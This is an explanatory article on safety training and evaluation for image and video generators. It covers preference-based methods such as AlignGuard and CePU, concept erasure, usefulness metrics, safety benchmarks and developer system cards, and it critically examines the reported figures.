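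Liu and colleagues also found that training on many concepts at once worked less well, perhaps because harm depends on context. A picture of a knife in a kitchen is harmless, for example, but a picture of someone threatening a colleague with one may not be. They therefore trained a separate adapter for each of the seven categories of harm. An adapter is a small correction added to the generator's original weights, which stay fixed. For a 1,000-by-1,000 weight matrix, the rank-4 adapters they used have 8,000 numbers to train instead of a million. Training each adapter took about two hours on a single GPU for Stable Diffusion 1.5, and about 18 hours for the larger Stable Diffusion XL.

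Seven adapters running together can interfere with one another, so the last stage merges them into one. The researchers ran 100 harmful prompts through the generator with each adapter in turn. For each neuron, they found which adapter most often gave the strongest response and copied that adapter's neuron into the merged adapter. Using only ten prompts for this step worked almost as well.

The merged adapter left 7% of the images unsafe. A single adapter trained on all the categories did worse. The paper reports that it left 16% unsafe on average, but the figures for the seven categories range from 16% to 22%, so the true average must be about 20%.

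The separate adapters were less specialised than their names suggest. The hate adapter cut the share of unsafe images on sexual prompts to 0.11, while the sexual-content adapter only cut it to 0.16. Liu and colleagues suggest that the categories share visual features, and that some hateful prompts contain sexual slurs. Another possibility is that all the adapters learned to make scenes more cheerful, since the language model that wrote CoProV2's safe captions had to make every one "very positive".

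### Results on Stable Diffusion

The main measure is again the inappropriate probability, the share of images from unsafe prompts that automatic classifiers flag. Liu and colleagues used two classifiers: NudeNet, which detects exposed body parts, and Q16, which detects a wider range of inappropriate content.

They measured image quality on 3,000 ordinary captions from COCO. FID compares the overall statistics of generated and real images (lower is better). CLIPScore measures how well an image matches its caption (higher is better).

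The AlignGuard paper compares its method with three ways of removing concepts. Safe Latent Diffusion steers each image away from listed concepts as the generator makes it. ESD, by Gandikota and colleagues, reverses a word's effect, and UCE edits the part of the network that connects words to pictures. All the results below are for Stable Diffusion 1.5.

| Method | Concepts given | CoProV2 | I2P | Unsafe Diffusion | FID | CLIPScore |
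|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original generator | – | 0.51 | 0.36 | 0.52 | 69.77 | 33.52 |
| Safe Latent Diffusion | 7 category names | 0.27 | 0.19 | 0.30 | 71.45 | 32.24 |
| ESD | 7 category names | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 72.98 | 29.61 |
| UCE | 7 category names | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.38 | 72.01 | 32.01 |
| Safe Latent Diffusion | 723 | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.31 | 72.48 | 32.49 |
| ESD | 723 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.12 | 117.29 | 19.01 |
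| UCE | 723 | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.03 | 245.36 | 3.06 |
| AlignGuard | 723 | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.16 | 70.96 | 32.32 |

AlignGuard reduced the share of flagged images by 86% on CoProV2's test prompts and by 69% on I2P, which was not used in training. (The paper's text gives 0.08 for I2P, but the table lists that figure for Stable Diffusion XL.) The classifiers flag 6% of images even from ordinary COCO captions, so a flagged share of 0.07 leaves little room for further measurable improvement.

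The comparison with other methods is less convincing. In the main results, the other methods had to remove only seven category names, such as "violence", whereas AlignGuard learned from thousands of pictures illustrating 723 concepts. ESD and UCE stopped working properly when given all 723. UCE then had the lowest score of any method on CoProV2, but mainly because it could hardly draw anything from a caption. Safe Latent Diffusion barely changed, although the paper reports that all three methods collapsed. Earlier methods reportedly handle up to about 100 concepts, so a fairer test would have given each one a carefully chosen list of about 100.

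Results on two other generators were similar. On CoProV2, the share of flagged images fell from 0.51 to 0.12 for Stable Diffusion 2.1 and from 0.49 to 0.09 for Stable Diffusion XL. Quality suffered more for Stable Diffusion XL, whose FID rose from 68.90 to 75.20. Increasing the adapter's rank from 4 to 16 reduced Stable Diffusion 1.5's share of flagged images to 0.03 but raised its FID to 77.67.

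These quality scores may miss some of the damage. Yousaf, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) found in *The Illusion of High Utility in Safety Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* that generators can keep good FID and CLIPScore figures while getting worse at drawing objects in the right number or colour. They re-tested other safety methods but not AlignGuard, which they list among those judged only by such scores.

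The share of flagged images also changed oddly with the amount of training data. It was 0.10 with 10% of the training pairs, 0.16 with 25%, 0.17 with 50% and 0.07 with all of them. Liu and colleagues conclude that more data helps, but only the full set gave a lower share than the 10% sample. With 8,000 test prompts, chance in the testing would move these figures by only about one percentage point, so results probably vary a good deal between training runs. If so, small differences elsewhere in the paper, such as 0.07 for its merging method against 0.09 for an existing one, are weak evidence that one method is better.

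Liu and colleagues recommend that developers who publish their generators merge the adapter into the weights first, since anyone could leave out an adapter that came as a separate file. Merging can't help with Stable Diffusion 1.5 because its original weights have been public for years.

### What to teach instead of a refusal

Liu and colleagues tested two visual equivalents of a language model's refusal as the preferred image for a harmful prompt. One was a completely black image, and the other was the unsafe image with a warning sign on top.

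| Preferred image | Inappropriate probability | FID | CLIPScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black image | 0.21 | 85.38 | 31.22 |
| Warning sign over the unsafe image | 0.16 | 70.01 | 33.05 |
| Similar safe image | 0.07 | 70.96 | 32.32 |

A generator that produced a black image for every harmful prompt should score close to zero, so a score of 0.21 means it learned to produce them only some of the time. A black image differs from the harmful one in every respect, so the pair doesn't show which part was harmful. Black images are also unlike anything the generator normally makes. The higher FID suggests that the training made ordinary images worse too.

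Training with the warning sign scored slightly higher than training with the safe image on both quality measures. Its safety score is hard to interpret because the sign was placed over an unsafe picture. A generator that learned to reproduce these images perfectly would draw the harmful scene with a sign over it, and a classifier could still flag the result. A sign on a plain background would have been a better test of refusal.

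The experiment shows which replacement is easiest to teach, but a developer might still want a visible refusal for other reasons, such as making it clear that the generator declined. Someone who asks for a battle and receives a picture of two soldiers talking doesn't know whether the generator misunderstood or declined.

### When both images get worse

The DPO loss depends only on the gap between the two errors. In the earlier example, the loss fell to 0.13 because the generator got better at the preferred image and worse at the rejected one. The loss would also be 0.13 if the generator got worse at both, with its error rising by 0.06 on the preferred image and by 0.10 on the rejected one.

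When Fu and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 on the second version of Pick-a-Pic, the gap between the model's errors on preferred and rejected images widened as intended, but both errors tended to rise. After long training, the pictures had oversaturated colours and faulty textures. DPO can similarly make a language model less likely to give the preferred answer. *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) reports that this can happen even when a model with eight billion parameters trains on a single example.

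The cause is that the two images often depend on the same parts of the network, so a change that spoils one can spoil the other. Fu and colleagues' correction, Diffusion-SDPO, weakens the push away from the rejected image when the two conflict. If g⁺ and g⁻ are the directions that raise the errors on the preferred and rejected images fastest, a small training step changes the preferred image's error by roughly

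$$-\eta\,\big(\lVert g^+\rVert^2 - \lambda\, g^+ \cdot g^-\big)$$

where η is the step size and λ is the weight on the rejected image. Ordinary DPO corresponds to a λ of 1. The preferred image is safe from damage as long as

$$\lambda \le \frac{\lVert g^+\rVert^2}{g^+ \cdot g^-}$$

whenever the product below the line is positive. If it is zero or negative, pushing away from the rejected image does no harm to the preferred one.

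Suppose g⁺ is (1, 0) and g⁻ is (2, 1). The fraction is then 1/2, so λ can be at most 0.5. With the usual λ of 1, the error on the preferred image would rise. In practice, Fu and colleagues calculate these directions for the network's output instead of for its millions of parameters, which adds almost nothing to the training time. Because this is an approximation, they use only part of the maximum λ, such as a tenth of it for DPO on Stable Diffusion 1.5.

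Corrected DPO beat ordinary DPO in 68% of comparisons, averaged over five automatic scores. But fine-tuning only on the preferred images did about as well on this generator, with an average ImageReward score of 0.66, compared with 0.62 for corrected DPO and 0.17 for ordinary DPO. The rejected images seem to be worth using on Stable Diffusion XL, where fine-tuning only on the preferred images lowered the average ImageReward score from 0.90 to 0.85, while corrected DPO raised it to 1.03.

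Fu and colleagues measured quality, not harm, and the correction might work differently on safety pairs. One reason to try it is that the two images in a safety pair are similar by design, and *Unintentional Unalignment* cites some research linking the problem in language models to preferred and rejected answers that differ only slightly. But the correction protects the preferred image by weakening the push away from the rejected one, which in a safety pair is the image the developer most wants to suppress. A developer might accept slightly worse pictures to get a stronger push.

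### Newer and faster generators

AlignGuard's three generators date from 2022 and 2023 and need dozens of denoising steps. Developers now often release faster versions too, made by training a copy to do in one to eight steps what the original does in 50 or more. *Haste Makes Waste?* (Ziv and Sharif, 2026) found that these fast versions often produce more unsafe images than the generators they copy. Existing methods for erasing concepts also worked less well on them, and erasing a concept before making the fast version didn't solve the problem. Making a slow generator safer therefore doesn't guarantee that its fast version will be safe.

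Patel, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Enabling Preference-driven Unlearning in Few-step Distilled Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, explain why DPO may suit fast generators poorly. In an ordinary diffusion model, the error in the predicted noise is proportional to the error in the predicted picture x̂₀:

$$\lVert x_0 - \hat{x}_0 \rVert^2 = \frac{1-\bar{\alpha}_t}{\bar{\alpha}_t}\,\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta \rVert^2$$

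DPO can therefore change the picture by adjusting the noise prediction. Some fast generators calculate the picture by mixing in part of the noisy image, so the equation no longer holds for them. Patel and colleagues' method, CePU, instead measures error by comparing the finished pictures that the network predicts from two neighbouring noise levels, which should match in a good fast generator. Training makes them match better for the preferred image and worse for the rejected one. A second term keeps the response to safe prompts close to the original.

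Five methods were trained on the same pairs, and NudeNet counted the exposed body parts in the images they generated from six sets of test prompts. LPIPS measures how much the images from harmless prompts changed, with 0 meaning no change.

| Training | DreamShaper V8, body parts | LPIPS | SD-Turbo, body parts | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3,120 | 0 | 876 | 0 |
| DPO | 260 | 0.077 | 60 | 0.157 |
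| DUO | 301 | 0.054 | 98 | 0.084 |
| PSO | 158 | 0.107 | 143 | 0.090 |
| AlignGuard | 217 | 0.101 | 16 | 0.137 |
| CePU | 130 | 0.083 | 6 | 0.079 |

Ordinary DPO removed over 90% of the detections on both fast generators, although Patel and colleagues describe it as transferring poorly to such models. CePU's advantage is clearer when the target is a real person. Before training, a face recogniser identified Angelina Jolie in 61% of the pictures that DreamShaper V8 made of her, and other celebrities in 68% of theirs. All five methods cut Jolie's rate to zero. But after ordinary DPO, the recogniser identified the other celebrities in only 9% of their pictures, compared with 33% after AlignGuard and 55% after CePU. DPO had evidently damaged the generator's ability to draw famous faces in general. On an older version of DreamShaper, none of the preference methods removed Jolie completely.

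These fast generators are still versions of the older Stable Diffusion models. FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3.5 instead use flow matching, in which the network predicts the direction from noise to image along a nearly straight line. *Offline Preference Optimization for Rectified Flow with Noise-Tracked Pairs* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adapts DPO to this design. Ordinary DPO adds fresh noise to a finished image, so it may train on points that the generator never passed through while making it. Lu and colleagues store the noise each image started from and train on points along the line between the two. They discarded about 16% of their prompts as potentially unsafe, and chose the preferred images with HPS 2.1, the scoring model with the strongest leaning towards attractive faces. They didn't try the method on pairs of safe and harmful images, though it would work on those too.

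Safety research on these generators has mostly used other methods. Ziv and Sharif's own method, DICE, is a form of concept erasure suited to fast generators. With DICE, 4.6% of FLUX Schnell's images were unsafe, compared with at least 16.1% with the earlier erasure methods. *SafeRoPE* (2026) rotates the parts of FLUX.1's internal representations linked to unsafe content, by an amount that depends on the estimated risk. Han and Lee's steering network also works with flow matching. It weakens only the parts of a prediction where the prompt and an unsafe concept push in the same direction, so images from harmless prompts should change little.

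### Automatic pairs and human judgements

In AlignGuard's pairs, the preferred image comes from a prompt written to be safe. This avoids a problem with SafeSora, where the preferred video may be only the milder of two gory ones, so DPO could teach a generator to get better at making gory videos. Using only the SafeSora pairs in which the preferred video has no harm tag could reduce this risk.

Automatic pairs are also easy to replace when the generator changes, because a program can make new pairs with the new generator. *Free Lunch Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models without Preference Image Pairs* points out that human preferences may stop being useful after such a change, for example from Stable Diffusion 1.5 to 3.0, and that collecting them again is expensive.

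However, nobody checks that the labels are right, and the two images may differ in irrelevant ways. *Direct Unlearning Optimization for Robust and Safe Text-to-Image Models* (2024), which introduced DUO, found that replacing the unsafe words in a prompt often changed unrelated parts of the picture. DUO instead makes the safe image by adding a moderate amount of noise to the unsafe one, then removing it while steering away from the unsafe concept. This mostly preserves the pose and background. Patel and colleagues made their pairs in a similar way.

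Editing a harmful image to make a safe counterpart works well for nudity, which is easy to see and remove. It is harder with a fake official document or a demeaning portrait, where no particular part of the picture is harmful. Patel and colleagues had a related problem when they tried to train a model not to generate ordinary objects. A picture of a church has no obvious preferred alternative, so they dropped the preferred image from that part of the loss.

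Automatic labels also omit how severe a harm is and how much people disagree about it. A program marks the safe image as better whether the other one shows a murder or a mildly rude gesture, and whether 95% or 30% of people would object to it. Because the tests also rely on classifiers, the results wouldn't reveal harms that classifiers tend to miss, such as the bias in many of DIVE's images.

None of these papers trains the same generator on automatic pairs and on human judgements to see which works better, but a useful version of that experiment would take little work. AlignGuard got from 0.51 to 0.10 with a tenth of its data, or about 1,570 pairs, which is fewer than the average SafeSora annotator judged. A small team could check that many pairs and discard those in which the rejected image is harmless or the preferred one is harmful. They could then train one generator on the remaining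 pairs and another on the same number of unchecked pairs. The results seem to vary between runs, so they would need to repeat the training several times. They would also need people rather than classifiers to judge the final images.

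## Checking whether harm has fallen and usefulness has survived

A developer can check whether preference training worked by giving the same prompts to the generator before and after training, then counting the harmful outputs and the unusable ones. The result depends heavily on which prompts the developer uses and who judges the outputs.

### What a sound test needs

The test prompts should be new to the generator, and preferably not written by the people who wrote the training prompts. AlignGuard worked less well on I2P than on held-out prompts from its own collection, so testing on the held-out prompts alone would have overstated the benefit.

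People should judge at least a sample of the outputs. If training has only taught the generator to show harm in ways that classifiers don't recognise, a classifier's scores will improve even though the outputs are still harmful. The judges need to see the prompt and the whole video, without knowing which version of the generator made it. Each output needs several judges because people disagree about harm.

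Any automatic scorer should also be independent of the generator's training. If a cost model often fails to detect knives in dim light, best-of-N training will favour dimly lit stabbings, and the same cost model will give the new generator a better score. A different scorer might detect the problem, unless it was trained on the same data and has the same weakness. SafeSora's experiment had no independent scorer.

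Developers should report each category of harm separately, since a large fall in one can hide a rise in another in a combined score. They also need to test whether the generator has become overcautious, using harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, such as requests for surgical diagrams, classical nudes or scenes from a war museum. Ordinary photo captions, like the COCO captions in AlignGuard's quality tests, are too different from harmful prompts to show this.

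To measure what training changed, developers have to switch off the filters or keep them identical when testing the generator before and after training. Otherwise a new filter could account for the whole improvement. They also need to test separately how well the generator resists deliberate misuse, because good results on ordinary prompts don't show this.

### How an average can mislead

Suppose a developer trains an image generator mostly on pairs about sex and violence. The preferred pictures are crisp, realistic photographs of clothed, uninjured people. Human judges then compare the generator before and after training, with these invented results:

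| Type of prompt | Number of prompts | What the judges count | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 500 | Harmful images | 60% | 15% |
| Violent | 300 | Harmful images | 50% | 25% |
| Hateful | 100 | Harmful images | 20% | 15% |
| Deceptive | 100 | Harmful images | 30% | 45% |
| **All harmful requests** | **1,000** | **Harmful images** | **50%** | **21%** |
| Everyday scenes | 900 | Usable images | 90% | 89% |
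| Medical | 50 | Usable images | 88% | 52% |
| Art | 50 | Usable images | 86% | 48% |
| **All harmless requests** | **1,000** | **Usable images** | **90%** | **85%** |

The developer could truthfully report that harm has fallen by more than half and that 85% of harmless requests still work. But training improved the generator's realism, so it now makes better fake news photographs. It also puts clothes on anatomical drawings and bandages on the wounds in a first-aid guide, which would make it nearly useless to a medical publisher.

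The 21% also depends on the mix of prompts. If nine in ten harmful requests were deceptive, with the rest divided equally among the other three categories, the share of harmful images would rise from 31% to 42% without any change to the generator. A company that knows roughly what its users ask for can weight the categories accordingly, but it should still publish the figure for each category, because other people may use the generator differently.

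### Testing video generators

In *T2VSafetyBench* (2024), Miao, Zhu and colleagues tested nine video generators on 14 aspects of safety. They drew these from the usage policies of OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic and from a survey of people who work on AI safety. The list includes copyright and three risks that arise only over the course of a video, such as when harmless frames form an offensive sequence.

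The researchers based the published scores on 689 of the collection's 5,151 prompts, with one video per prompt from each generator. GPT-4o received the prompt and one frame per second of video, and estimated how far the video matched a definition of unsafe content. Videos that scored above 50% counted as unsafe. Sixty volunteers also judged the videos, with at least three people watching each one in full.

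The correlation between GPT-4o's judgments and the volunteers' was highest for public figures (0.896) and lowest (0.627) for harm that emerges from linking several elements of a video, such as a series of subtitles. Miao and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o is a reasonable judge for large tests.

That seems too generous for comparisons between individual generators. For the generator Luma, GPT-4o called 33.8% of the videos unsafe and people called 39.1% unsafe, but these averages are close partly because errors in opposite directions cancelled out. GPT-4o was more lenient than people on borderline sexual content, calling 38.2% unsafe compared with 60.0%, and stricter on linked elements, at 37.5% compared with 22.2%. Despite the close averages, Luma ranked third for safety according to GPT-4o and fifth according to people.

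Some of the figures also rest on very few videos. The copyright percentages for most generators are multiples of one twenty-first, so that aspect probably had only 21 prompts, and a single video would shift a generator's score by nearly five percentage points.

The scores are now out of date, since the generators date from 2024. The volunteers found between 18.9% and 61.9% of each generator's videos unsafe. Open-Sora-Plan had the lowest percentage, although it is an open model with no means of detecting harmful content. Miao and colleagues attribute several of its low scores to weak ability; for instance, it often failed to produce a recognisable public figure.

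A better test would count unrecognisable videos separately. If a generator gets 100 harmful prompts and produces 20 harmful videos, 30 safe ones and 50 unrecognisable ones, its harm rate is 20%, but 40% of its recognisable videos are harmful. If the next version produces only recognisable videos, its harm rate could rise to 40%, which a developer who had looked only at the 20% would not expect.

The same problem reappears in *VMDT* (2025), which tested four open video generators and Luma. The open generators had no built-in way to refuse, so every harmful prompt got through. When the researchers rephrased the prompts as more complicated scenes, the generators struggled to show the intended harm, which the paper attributes to limited ability rather than greater safety. Luma was the safest overall, but its safeguards still let through many prompts about physical harm.

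*SafeGen-Bench* (2026) extends testing to generators that animate a starting image. Its images come from existing datasets, and GPT-4o wrote a prompt for each one, intended to produce a harmful video. The paper covers five generators and ten categories of harm, and reports a trade-off between video quality and safety. Existing text and image filters had an 80% failure rate across seven of the categories. Testing with a starting image is closer to what happened with Grok than testing with text prompts alone.

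### Usefulness scores that miss the damage

Yousaf and colleagues argue that FID and CLIPScore, the usual checks on usefulness, are too coarse. A picture of two vases can get a good CLIPScore even if the prompt was for three, because both are about vases.

Several safety methods were retested with TIFA and GenEval. TIFA turns each prompt into questions about the image, which an AI model answers by looking at it. For a prompt about a bird with a yellow beak, the questions might be whether there is a bird and what colour its beak is. TIFA has 4,081 prompts with about six questions each. GenEval has 553 prompts and checks whether the right objects appear in the right number and colour.

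The table shows some of the results for Stable Diffusion 1.4. DES retrains the part of the generator that interprets the prompt, RECE and MACE erase concepts, and SAGE is the researchers' own extension of DES. The second column gives the percentage of images generated from I2P's sexual prompts that a nudity classifier flagged. Lower is better for that column and for FID, and higher is better for the rest.

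| Method | Flagged | FID | CLIPScore | TIFA | GenEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original generator | 34.3 | 17.23 | 26.5 | 76.3 | 60.8 |
| DES | 1.2 | 16.23 | 25.5 | 71.6 | 56.7 |
| RECE | 6.0 | 17.51 | 26.0 | 74.8 | 56.2 |
| MACE | 6.3 | 24.87 | 23.8 | 62.6 | 36.2 |
| Safe Latent Diffusion | 20.8 | 21.85 | 25.5 | 73.9 | 58.4 |
| SAGE | 1.2 | 15.93 | 26.4 | 75.4 | 59.8 |

DES is the clearest case of hidden damage. Its FID improved and its CLIPScore fell by only one point, but its TIFA score fell by 4.7 points. The damage was worst for prompts about food, where the score dropped from 84.1 to 71.1, even though DES is meant to suppress sexual content. (The paper describes the overall loss as 6.2% and the loss on food as 13.0%, but the first figure is relative and the second is in points.)

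The older scores sometimes reveal a problem. MACE got much worse on FID and CLIPScore too, but those scores understated it. On GenEval prompts that asked for two different objects, MACE's success rate fell from 34.9% to 8.8%.

Yousaf and colleagues think the damage arises because safety training squeezes prompts together. A text encoder turns each prompt into a list of numbers, z, and the generator relies on differences between these lists to tell prompts apart. The researchers measure the spread of B prompts as their average squared distance from the mean:

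$$S = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B} \lVert z_i - \bar{z} \rVert^2$$

DES reduced the spread to 0.80 times its original value, and the prompt categories that shrank most tended to lose the most on TIFA. This is only a correlation, but the researchers also tested the link by adding a penalty for shrinking to DES, which raised TIFA from 71.6 to 74.5 with almost no change in safety. A different penalty, which keeps similar prompts in the same relation to one another, raised TIFA to 76.0 when used alone, with slightly more unsafe images. Lost spread therefore probably explains only part of the drop in TIFA.

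This explanation fits methods that retrain the text encoder, but it may not apply to DPO, which changes how the generator predicts noise. Preference training can also cause such damage, though. In a test reported in the paper's appendix, AlignGuard lowered Stable Diffusion 2.1's TIFA score from 79.1 to 75.9. The score for actions fell by more than five points, while the score for counting rose by about one.

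TIFA is a better check than FID, but its prompts are mostly ordinary. A generator could pass every question about dogs and vases and still refuse to draw a surgical diagram. Developers would have to write similar questions for medical and artistic prompts to detect such refusals.

### When suppressing one harm affects another

Real experiments have found something partly similar to the rise in deceptive images in the invented example. In *When Safety Collides* (2026), Xiang, Hong and colleagues studied the steering method Safe Latent Diffusion. They changed which harms the method steered away from as Stable Diffusion 1.5 generated images from 500 sexual and 500 violent prompts, taken from Miao and colleagues. Automatic classifiers judged the images.

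| Steering away from | Harmful images, sexual prompts | Harmful images, violent prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 52.8% |
| Hate | 72.4% | 34.6% |
| Sexual content | 3.2% | 26.4% |
| Violence | 59.4% | 6.2% |
| Illegal activity | 64.6% | 18.6% |
| Hate and sexual content | 5.8% | 20.4% |
| All seven categories | 48.8% | 13.6% |

Steering away from hate slightly worsened results on sexual prompts. Steering away from every category of harm at once worked far less well on those prompts than steering away from sexual content alone.

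For example, suppose sexual content lies to the east on a map, so the safe direction for a sexual prompt is one step west, or (−1, 0). Suppose also that the direction away from hate is half a step east and one step south, or (0.5, −1). Following that second direction moves the image closer to sexual content. Averaging the two gives (−0.25, −0.5), which moves the image only a quarter as far west as the first direction alone.

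The evidence for weakened protection is much stronger than the evidence for an outright increase. The rise from 67.2% to 72.4% is 26 images out of 500. With a more detailed list of hateful terms, the rate rose only to 67.4%, and on Stable Diffusion 3, a newer generator, it went from 51.0% to 50.2%. But steering that generator away from all the categories still left 18.2% of images harmful, compared with 7.8% when steering away from sexual content alone.

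Xiang and colleagues propose checking at every denoising step which category of harm the image is moving towards, and steering away from only that category. On a larger set of prompts covering seven kinds of harm, this cut the share of harmful images from 25.2% to 9.8%. The method takes about 2.6 times as long, because the generator has to make a separate prediction for each category.

None of these experiments used preference training. In AlignGuard, by contrast, the adapter trained against hate also greatly reduced unsafe images from sexual prompts. Training against one harm can evidently reduce another, leave it unchanged or possibly make it worse. Developers can't tell from the training data which will happen, so they need to test every category, including those the training didn't target.

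Harm rates are also hard to compare between papers. Xiang and colleagues and the AlignGuard paper both tested Stable Diffusion 1.5 on CoProV2 prompts with the same two classifiers, but one reports 28% of images as harmful and the other 51%. Different samples of prompts or classifier settings could explain the gap. A comparison is reliable only when the same team has tested both generators in the same way.

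### What developers disclose

According to OpenAI's September 2026 system card for ChatGPT Images 2.5, a language model checks each request before it reaches the generator. A separate model, trained to reason about the prompt's intent and OpenAI's policies, then checks the input text and images and the finished picture.

The card does not describe any preference-based safety training for the generator itself. It mentions that some training data came from users and "human trainers", but not whether this data included comparisons between images. The card therefore does not show whether OpenAI uses such training.

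Its test results show why separate categories matter and why a small change may mean little. The share of test prompts that ended in an unsafe image reaching the user fell from 1.64% with Images 2.0 to 1.09% with one of the new models and 1.41% with the other. For prompts about violent and nonviolent wrongdoing, the share rose from 2.45% to 2.86% and 3.27%. The wrongdoing percentages are consistent with a set of 245 prompts, which would mean the number of unsafe images rose from six to seven and eight.

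OpenAI checked such differences with McNemar's test, which uses only the prompts where the two models had different outcomes. Suppose 12 prompts changed from unsafe to safe and 3 from safe to unsafe. If the models were equally safe, each change would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least this uneven would occur about 3.5% of the time. That is below the usual threshold of 5%, so the improvement would count as statistically significant. None of the card's changes in unsafe images shown to users met this threshold, including the overall fall.

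The card gives no results for harmless prompts. A filter that blocked every anatomical drawing could therefore improve the published figures, and the card would not show that harmless drawings had been blocked too. OpenAI also used automatic labels, which it acknowledges may contain errors. It has since released a newer version (*Introducing Images 2.6*, 2026), and its *Deployment safety* page lists a separate system card for that version.

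OpenAI's September 2025 system card for its video generator *Sora 2* describes filtering the training data and running classifiers on prompts, video frames and audio transcripts. The product is no longer available, according to a notice on OpenAI's *Launching Sora responsibly* (2025). Some developers do publish accounts of preference training, such as the *Z-Image* paper, but they present it mainly as a way to improve quality.

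Outside testers can measure a product's behaviour but can rarely identify its cause. *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL, Doubao 1.8* (2026) covers two image products as well as several chatbots. On the T2ISafety test, 52% of responses from Google's Nano Banana Pro were safe, compared with 40% for ByteDance's Seedream 4.5. According to the paper, Google's product tended to alter harmful prompts and return a milder picture, while Seedream either blocked the request or produced something highly toxic.

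A generator that has learned from preference pairs to avoid gore could also produce a milder picture. Developers could separate the causes by publishing results for the generator before and after preference training, with the filters and prompt rewriting switched off. They already have both versions, so the main extra cost would be paying people to judge the images.
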